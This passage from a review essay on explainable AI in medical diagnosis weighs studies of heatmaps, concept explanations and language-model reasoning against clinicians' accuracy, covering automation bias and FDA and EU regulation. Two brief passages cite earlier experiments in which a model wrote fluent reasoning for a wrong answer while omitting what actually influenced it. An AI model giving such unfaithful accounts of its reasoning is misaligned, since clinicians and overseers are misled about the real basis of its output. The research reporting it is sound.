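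*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) did find that explanations improved accuracy. In the study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 skin images, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They were helped by a classifier related to a concept bottleneck model. Dermatologists had annotated some of its training images with the visual signs they use, and it could name the sign it was most confident about and mark where it appeared. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 79.9% when they saw only the classifier's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation.

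The gain in accuracy was statistically significant but amounted to less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The gain didn't depend on their experience. The researchers tracked where the dermatologists looked, using webcams for 51 and a dedicated device for the other 25. The gain was significant only in the webcam group.

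The result is hard to credit to the explanations alone, because every dermatologist saw the same images twice, with the explanations always second, and some of the gain could come from the second look. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely, because research on radiologists suggests that doctors remember few of the images they have seen.

The second difficulty is that agreeing more often with a good classifier raises accuracy even if the clinician's judgement doesn't improve. On the 753 readings with usable eye-tracking data, the dermatologists agreed with the classifier 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them. The classifier scored 86.5% on test images, better than the dermatologists did with its help. The explanations may have improved their judgement, or only made them follow the classifier slightly more often.

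The eye-tracking shows that doctors looked more closely when they disagreed with the classifier. With explanations, they averaged 22.7 fixations, or pauses of the eye, when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. But the gap was almost as large without explanations (19.6 and 14.2).

The same group had found no significant gain in an earlier study, which showed every sign the classifier had detected, including doubtful ones. Chanda and colleagues suspect that so much information confused people.

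### When more explanation lowered accuracy

A breast cancer study supports this suspicion, though its design leaves other possibilities open. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images without help, then ten with each of four versions of an AI system, each giving more detail than the last.

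| What the system showed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its diagnosis | 73.6% |
| Also the probability of each diagnosis | 74.1% |
| Also the tumour's estimated location | 66.3% |
| Also high- and low-confidence areas within that location | 66.8% |

Adding the location lowered accuracy by about seven points, a statistically significant drop. Clinicians took about 55% longer with the most detailed version than with the simplest, and found it harder to understand. They did better with any of the four versions than with no AI.

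All the clinicians used the versions in the same order, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. Rezaeian and colleagues also recorded the system's diagnosis as the clinician's own unless the clinician disagreed with it. On average, clinicians agreed with the version that first showed the location as much as with the simplest one but were right less often, so the system may have made more mistakes in that round. This could happen if the rounds used different images. The scoring also pulls clinicians' accuracy towards that of the system, which was 81% in earlier tests, so it may exaggerate the advantage over no AI.

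The explanations made little difference to clinicians' trust, which they rated after each image, and none of the differences between versions was significant. With every version, trust rose by 0.75 to 0.94 points on a five-point scale compared with what clinicians had reported before the experiment. Using the system seems to have affected trust more than having it explained. Ratings of trust and agreement were closely correlated (0.85), so clinicians who say they trust the advice may mostly mean that it matches their own opinion.

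### Heatmaps in a working emergency department

Almost all of these studies took place outside patient care. One exception took place in two San Diego emergency departments in spring 2020, where doctors could see a coloured map beside each chest X-ray. Ud Din and colleagues say that 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses, and they call the study an important counterpoint to laboratory results.

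The original report, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020), describes a survey of the 45 physicians about the tool, with 202 responses, each about one X-ray. The study did not compare diagnoses made with and without the tool. The tool's main output was a map of the probability of pneumonia at each pixel, which the network had learned to estimate. The map was therefore the prediction itself, not an explanation of a separate diagnosis.

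Physicians called the tool easy to use in 178 of the responses and reported that it had contributed to a decision in 41, or 20%. Of these 41, 12 concerned the treatment plan, 11 the choice of tests and 6 the final diagnosis, and some physicians ticked more than one. Several mentioned ordering a COVID-19 test because of the map, and some of those tests came back positive.

Six of 202 final diagnoses is a small share, so the review is right that the tool rarely decided a diagnosis. But physicians do not always know what has influenced them, and those who liked or disliked the tool may have been more willing to answer. The study therefore shows that doctors used the map a little, but not whether an explanation changes how they treat a prediction.

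### Written reasoning from a language model

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which may help clinicians more than heatmaps do. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, typing their answers instead of choosing from a list. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

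The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without help. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help, 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. The 7.2-point difference is the best evidence here that explanations improve accuracy, but its uncertainty range runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and similar factors, the difference was no longer significant at the usual level.

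The format also affected the model's accuracy, which was 80% when it was asked to reason step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% for the first diagnosis when it gave a list. Radiologists who read the reasoning therefore had more accurate advice as well as more explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this in two ways, with different results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, the step-by-step group stayed ahead. When they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the format had no significant effect, and the list group (95.8%) did slightly better than the step-by-step group (94.0%), with the single-diagnosis group at 89.6%. This restriction removes the cases where the format could have mattered most, so it may hide a real effect.

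The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's, depending on whether the model's diagnosis and its explanation were correct. For the list, it counts matches with the first item.

| Format | Both right | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
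| Step-by-step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes. It does seem to help more than a list of diagnoses, but not more than a single diagnosis, since radiologists shared the model's wrong answer about as often with the reasoning as without it. The clearest advantage of the reasoning was that radiologists accepted more right answers, and they did so at least as often when the reasoning contained errors. We would expect this if the text was persuasive, whether or not they checked it.

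The figures are an imperfect measure of reliance because the researchers did not record what the radiologists would have answered alone, so some matches are mistakes they would have made anyway. The model was also wrong on different cases in each format, which could explain part of the high figures for the list if its wrong first items were more tempting. Drawing on psychology, Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility. They add that a list might work better with a more accurate model.

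None of this shows whether the reasoning was faithful. The planted-hint experiments in the previous section showed that a model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer without mentioning what led to it. Radiologists who accept advice more readily when it comes with an argument would be more likely to accept such wrong answers.

### When the system is wrong

A randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) tested whether heatmaps keep a biased model from misleading clinicians. In the trial, 457 American hospital clinicians judged why patients in written cases had acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions were systematically biased, for instance towards pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heatmaps for these predictions highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the illness, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the bias.

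Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them, a difference that was not significant. Heatmaps had helped researchers expose the COVID-19 shortcut, but they were looking for a fault and tested each suspicion with an experiment. Clinicians working through cases did not detect the bias from heatmaps reliably enough to be safe.

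Other studies mostly had similar results. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions made radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their review because people, not software, had designed its explanations. In an eye-tracking study, also outside the review, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

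The six safety tests in the review are small. In one, ten clinicians went along with the system 86% of the time, whichever explanation they saw, although the researchers had deliberately included cases that it got wrong. In another, with six clinicians, explanations increased confidence in both right and wrong predictions. The review also counts the breast cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues as a safety test with a negative result. But that study reports overall accuracy without separating the system's right answers from its wrong ones, so it provides little evidence about automation bias.

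Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, deliberately used a poor system. They showed X-rays of arms and hands to 40 qualified radiographers, who take such images professionally, and 54 student radiographers. Each participant made an initial decision, then saw a heatmap, and then saw the system's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. The system was right on 12 of the 21 examinations, or 57%. Nine of the 21 showed an abnormality, so a program that always answered "normal" would have done equally well.

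The feedback improved accuracy except when the system was wrong or when students read X-rays that showed an abnormality. The second exception matters because hospitals most want to prevent missed fractures, and students are the people they might most hope to help.

Participants' trust fell over the course of the study, which was appropriate given how inaccurate the system was. A study that treated higher trust as a success would have counted this as a failure. The same problem affects the review's 24 positive results for trust, because a rise in trust is an improvement only if users had trusted the system less than its accuracy warranted.

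### Explanations that make clinicians compare

The two safety tests with positive results both used designs meant to slow clinicians down. In one, the system showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with the clearest benefit for specialists. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, and they became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the system. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing alternatives takes active thought, whereas a doctor can look at a highlighted region passively.

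This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The same research group, led by Federico Cabitza, ran both studies, which included only 16 and 10 clinicians. Showing clinicians similar cases has not always helped. The sonographers who estimated fetal age improved a lot with a prototype model's predictions, but did not improve significantly from seeing its prototypes.

The strongest result for this kind of explanation concerns trust among people who were not medical experts. In the review's largest study, 118 participants each saw one of three kinds of explanation for an AI's decisions about medical images. Some saw counterfactual images, which are versions of the original altered in a way that would have changed the AI's decision. They reported more trust and satisfaction than participants who saw either of two kinds of heatmap, but this doesn't show that their trust was more justified.

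Explanations that name clinical findings have also done well in small studies. The closest comparison comes from three prostate MRI studies that tested explanations on radiologists for much the same task. In two of them, with ten radiologists each, the radiologists rated heatmap-type methods poorly, complained that the maps marked the wrong places, and did not detect lesions better with them. In the third, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately with an interactive system that gave explanations based on clinical concepts. The three studies used different systems and designs, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the difference.

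### Telling clinicians how reliable the system is

A clinician could also use a system well without knowing how it reached its answer, if she knew how often it was right for similar patients. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue this for physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, based on a controlled experiment with 272 people. They report that people made better decisions when told the system's accuracy on similar past cases, but not when told its overall accuracy. The improvement was largest when the system was confident and wrong.

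The 272 participants do not appear to have been physicians. The number and the design match those of *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by four of the same five researchers. Its participants were American adults, recruited online and paid $4 plus a bonus, who predicted from census-style data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year.

Each participant made 40 predictions. One group worked alone, and the other four saw the answers of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Of these four, one saw only the answers, and the others also saw either the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer, or its accuracy on similar people. To calculate accuracy on similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree sorts people into subgroups, and participants saw the share of that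 person's subgroup that the AI had classified correctly.

The researchers made the displayed figure suitably low for half of the AI's eight wrong answers and misleadingly high for the other half. Confidence scores and local accuracy both helped participants tell when to trust the AI, with local accuracy helping slightly more. Behzad and colleagues report that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions compared with none, whereas Gurney and colleagues report no benefit from the overall figure.

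The idea deserves a test on clinicians, but the feedback in the experiment would be hard to reproduce on a ward. Participants learned whether they were right after every decision, so they could quickly find out when the AI was unreliable, whereas a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never hear of it. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to trust a system more through exposure than through explanation, since participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the AI. If so, the feedback may have mattered as much as the displayed figure.

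The other difficulty is that there may be few similar cases. A hospital might want to tell a radiologist how often its software has been right about small, hazy nodules in people under 50, but have only 20 such nodules with a confirmed diagnosis. If the software's true accuracy in that group is 80%, the accuracy measured on 20 cases could easily fall anywhere between 60% and 95%. A broader group would give a steadier figure, but one less specific to the patient.

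## What hospitals and regulators accept in place of interpretability

Opacity is probably not the main barrier to the uptake of medical AI, because medical imaging has by far the most approved neural networks, even though nobody can follow a calculation that starts from pixels. Reviews still often blame slow uptake on opacity. For example, *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision support and the prediction of adverse events* (Oei, Bakkes and colleagues, 2025) names mistrust as one of the main problems that black-box models create, because a clinician who can't follow the reasoning has to trust the result blindly.

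### Opaque devices on the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 authorisations from 1995 to the end of 2025, 331 of them in 2025.

| FDA specialty panel | Authorisations | Share |
|---|---|---|
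| Radiology | 1,094 | 76.5% |
| Cardiovascular | 136 | 9.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 4.5% |
| Anaesthesiology | 26 | 1.8% |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 24 | 1.7% |
| Haematology | 20 | 1.4% |
| All others | 65 | 4.5% |

Radiology's share of FDA-approved AI medical devices peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) had 1,614 entries by September 2026.

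These counts overstate how many opaque models make diagnoses. A new version of an old device can count as a separate authorisation, and 465 of the radiology entries are general software for processing or managing images. Lee and Youn also stress that authorisation doesn't mean hospitals have adopted a device. The list doesn't show how often hospitals use a device, or whether the device explains its output.

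The list also undercounts software for other kinds of data, because American law exempts some programs that work from patients' records. This exemption accounts for part of radiology's lead.

Even so, over a thousand authorisations show that companies can sell opaque imaging devices. About 96% of the devices on the list went through the 510(k) route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA must find such a device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, in its intended use, technology and performance tests. The company doesn't have to show that a person can follow the device's calculation.

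Lee and Youn attribute radiology's lead to early digitisation, large sets of labelled images, well-defined tasks, and equipment makers that added AI to machines they already sold. Another likely reason is that radiologists can check much of the output themselves. If software marks a nodule, the radiologist can look at the spot and decide whether the software is right. An intensive care doctor cannot check a predicted 30% risk of death this way, so opacity may be a bigger obstacle for forecasts than for image reading.

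### A randomised trial of an opaque tool

The Swedish MASAI trial tested an opaque tool much as researchers test a drug, by randomly assigning about 106,000 women in the public breast screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, software first scored each examination from 1 to 10, then one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also gave these radiologists decision support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the software as Transpara, a commercial convolutional network authorised in the United States and the EU.

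An early analysis of 80,033 women checked the safety of screening with the software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, and that the software cut the number of readings by 44%.

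Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard method. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common in the software group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The detection rates and percentages imply about 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.77 without it. If the two groups were the same size, that is roughly 82 women against 94, and a difference of 12 could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that the new method was not worse by more than a set margin, and the trial showed this.

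The rise in the share of cancers caught at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, may not be stronger evidence than the interval cancer results, because it is partly a result of how the percentage is calculated. If the software had found the extra cancers without preventing a single interval cancer, the share would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.77), or 78.3%, about two thirds of the improvement. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening without harm from the delay, or might never have caused illness. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

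The trial supports using the software without anyone understanding how the network scores an image. It did not include an interpretable model, so it can't show whether one would have done as well. It tested radiologists working with the software, so the result wouldn't carry over to software reading images without them.

The trial also tested only one version, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rules, a cancer below the top score gets one reader instead of two, so an update would change which cancers get a second reader. This update appears to be an improvement, but the trial's results don't establish that.

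Moving a system to a new hospital can matter as much as updating it to a new version. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared in the following 39 months, while the first radiologist caught 43.7% and raised slightly fewer false alarms. When the researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the cut-off, a problem the large retrospective test hadn't revealed.

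### What clinicians ask for

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports on 16 interviews held in the Netherlands in 2024, eight with clinicians and eight with people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians mainly wanted to judge whether a model suited the patient in front of them. They asked where the training data came from, how many patients it included and who was left out. One gave the example of a model that doesn't apply to pregnant women.

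They also wanted performance figures they could use to make decisions. Several were familiar with AUROC but could not say whether a given value was good enough to act on. They preferred sensitivity, specificity and false positives at the cut-off they would use. Both groups wanted specific warnings about when not to use a tool, but they disagreed about how to deliver them. Some developers wanted the software to block patients outside its scope. Some clinicians objected that they could judge for themselves whether a patient was in scope, or that doctors would ignore yet another pop-up.

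*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, found that clinicians cared more about how to interpret and act on a model's output than about its inner workings. One said, "You won't have to understand everything either." Others, however, complained that they had too little information about how a model worked.

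Some clinicians explored models by changing the inputs. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the prediction changed. This shows how the model responds to age, but the new prediction is for a typical 70-year-old, who may differ from a fit 80-year-old in ways that matter. This method also requires named fields such as age, which a chest X-ray doesn't have.

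The interviews suggest several reasons for slow adoption that have little to do with opacity:

- **Workflow.** One developer said that some doctors won't use a tool if they have to look something up in another system.
- **Added value.** Some participants saw little use in a model that repeats a doctor's reasoning with the same variables. This is a problem for readable risk scores in particular, because their inputs are usually facts that the doctor already knows.
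- **Responsibility.** Clinicians answer for their decisions, but most said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess a model. They relied on developers and on review boards, and felt that the law and their institutions gave them little support if something went wrong.
- **Local testing.** Developers reported that doctors want to try a model on their own institution's data first.

Oei and colleagues regard opacity as a serious problem, but they recommend that every hospital test a model on its own patients. They would then judge it by patients' outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial. They also warn about alarm fatigue, when staff receive so many alerts that they stop responding. In the programmes they cite, a nurse reviewed the automated warnings and passed on the ones that needed action.

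The Dutch evidence is limited. Only 8 of the 26 invited clinicians took part, all from academic or specialist centres, and they were probably more interested in AI than most. The interviewer asked what information they wanted, not what had stopped them from using a tool. The sample documents they saw also described a Bayesian network, which is easier to follow than a deep network, so they were less likely to raise opacity than if they had been shown a tool that reads scans.

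### American law treats scans and notes differently

The FDA regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. Congress created one for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians to choose tests, diagnoses or treatments, in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, explains how it reads the law. Software has to meet four conditions to be exempt:

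1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

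The first condition excludes every program that analyzes scans, however interpretable it is. For example, software that calculates the Brock score for lung nodules from measurements a radiologist has typed in could qualify. Software that measures the nodule could not, because the guidance classifies finding the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as image analysis.

The guidance lists discharge summaries among the kinds of medical information that exempt software may analyse. So a network that reads notes may not be a device, whereas one that reads scans always is, even though notes and scans are both unstructured data. The guidance also gives pairs of similar programs that it treats differently.

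| Software the FDA would leave alone | Software it would regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and stroke events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same, but predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant from clinical characteristics | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
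| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | The same, but also analyses the image to produce the findings |

The first two pairs differ mainly in how quickly someone has to act. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that time pressure increases automation bias. The agency treated urgency as part of the third condition in 2022 and now treats it as part of the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that this doesn't change the overall approach and that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

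### What it means to review the basis

The guidance asks for less than the interpretable model that the fourth condition seems to demand. It recommends that developers identify the inputs and explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the general method (the guidance gives AI techniques as an example), the patients in the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected values for the patient. These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software", so the guidance does not rule out a neural network.

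Most of the list matches what the Dutch clinicians asked for, and a company could provide those items without making any part of the calculation readable. According to the guidance, seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient also helps clinicians. A language model's written reasoning might appear to show this, but the planted-hint experiments showed that it can leave out what influenced the model, so a clinician could review the reasoning carefully and still miss the real basis for the output.

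Software that fails the fourth condition can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and the company needs whatever authorisation its level of risk requires. When software bases its advice on records, American law therefore lets the developer either give clinicians a basis they can review or submit the product to the regulator. Developers of software that analyses images don't have this choice.

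Device review can be much less demanding than the Swedish trial. A 510(k) device must be equivalent to an earlier one, which may never have gone through a trial with patients. Only 17 of the 1,430 authorisations used premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, which requires clinical evidence. A company can also make certain updates after authorisation without a new submission if it described them in advance in a predetermined change control plan. Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to monitor how AI devices perform once hospitals are using them.

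Generative models, which produce text or images, are a harder case. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. That statement doesn't cover software that meets the exemption. In August the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate such devices. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the proposal includes assessing the model's competency through benchmarks and clinical confirmation, then monitoring it in proportion to risk. This is closer to how medical schools examine doctors than to an inspection of how a device works.

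### European law asks for usable output

In the European Union, AI in a medical device must satisfy both the existing Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act of 2024. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. According to *Applications, image analysis, and interpretation of computer vision in medical imaging* (Matsuzaka and Iyoda, 2026), most AI devices for radiology fall into the classes that need this assessment.

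These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, an amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the deadline for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027.

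Matsuzaka and Iyoda summarise the Act as requiring explainability. The articles themselves are more modest:

- **Transparency (Article 13).** A high-risk system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its accuracy, its limits and the patients it is meant for. They must describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable".
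- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system.
- **Explanation of a decision (Article 86).** A person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. This right covers systems on the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage of patients. An ordinary diagnostic device isn't on that list.

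Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not forbid black-box networks. A hospital could use one and still comply if it had good documentation, trained staff and a way to reject the network's advice. A heatmap might count as a tool for interpreting the output, but the Act sets no test of whether the heatmap is faithful to the network.

The Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation but doesn't prescribe a fixed series of trials, so a doctor can't tell from a device's approval how good the evidence is. One of the Dutch clinicians wanted stages like the phases of a drug trial, but overstated the problem by saying that the regulation has no clinical validation step.

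### The case for validation

In both legal systems, an opaque model can reach patients based on evidence of its performance. Some ethicists and doctors approve of this. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments whose workings nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and lithium's mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks patients care more about whether something works than whether their doctor can explain why. He argues that choosing a less accurate model exposes them to avoidable harm, and he calls a general preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice" when there is no evidence of an offsetting benefit.

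Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors can't reliably use post-hoc explanations to decide whether to trust a particular prediction, and that thorough testing in varied settings is a more direct way to make models safe. Rudin also rejects post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, but concludes that developers should build interpretable models.

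Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that the comparison with drugs refutes only the view that medicine should never use opaque systems, and doesn't show that interpretability is worthless when a readable alternative exists. They also argue that an accurate model may not improve patients' health, because the benefit depends on how doctors respond to it. If doctors ignore black boxes, a less accurate tool that they do use could do more good. Designers would then have a reason to prefer readable models even if doctors' preference for them were mere prejudice.

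The first reply is convincing. The second is a good argument for trials in which doctors use the tool, as in Sweden, and such a trial can support using a black box. There is little evidence from radiology that doctors generally ignore opaque tools, at least for tasks where they can check the output themselves. Experiments on trust also suggest that an explanation can make doctors accept wrong advice, so doctors who use a tool more don't always use it better.

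The comparison with drugs is also weak because an aspirin tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, while a network's behaviour can change with the scanner, the patients and the software version. The British sites needed a new cut-off for this reason. Validation therefore has to be local and repeated, which many hospitals can't afford. But readable models need it too, as the Mayo formula's weaker results in Turkey showed.

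### Error detection, consent and responsibility

Interpretability's clearest advantage over validation is in finding errors. HACHI's developers noticed the leaked scan results in their first head injury formula by reading its questions, whereas the leak had improved the formula's results in ordinary testing on the same hospitals' records. A trial on new patients might have exposed it eventually, but at far greater cost. Defenders of validation can answer that this is a reason for developers to inspect models before release, but doesn't show that a clinician needs to follow each prediction at the bedside.

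*Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026), an essay by a computer science student, gives another example, a sepsis alert sold by Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues found that the alert performed worse than Epic had claimed and caused many false alarms. It also relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. Hackstadt blames the model for being a black box, but Wong and colleagues described it as a penalised logistic regression, which people can read if they have the formula. Hospitals couldn't inspect it because Epic kept it private. Disclosure would have helped more here than a simpler design, and independent testing revealed the problem.

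Hackstadt also argues that a clinician who can't explain a recommendation can't obtain fully informed consent. London's examples answer the general claim well, since patients consent to lithium without knowing how it works. They need to know the risks, benefits and alternatives, and a validated black box can be presented with its error rates for similar patients. A patient may still want to know which facts about her led to the advice, so that she can correct any that are wrong. She can find the mistake if a risk score wrongly counts her as a smoker, but neither she nor her doctor may ever learn that a network misread an old note. A list of the extracted facts that the network used would help, even if the rest of the calculation stayed opaque.

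The argument from responsibility is that it is unfair to blame a doctor for following advice she could not judge. A hospital could address this by accepting responsibility for the tools it approves, as it does for much of its equipment, so that the doctor is responsible only for using them as instructed. The Dutch clinicians were already relying on institutions in this way, without clear rules to protect them. Even with such rules, a doctor would have to decide when to overrule the tool for an unusual patient, and knowing its average accuracy would not help her much.

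Hackstadt ranks rigorous validation first, interpretable design second, and post-hoc explanation last, which he would use only to audit a whole model. Where an interpretable model is less accurate, he would offer hospitals both that model and the more accurate one. London and Hackstadt therefore agree that an interpretable but untested model is a poor choice. They disagree mainly about how much accuracy a hospital should give up for a model that its staff can question.
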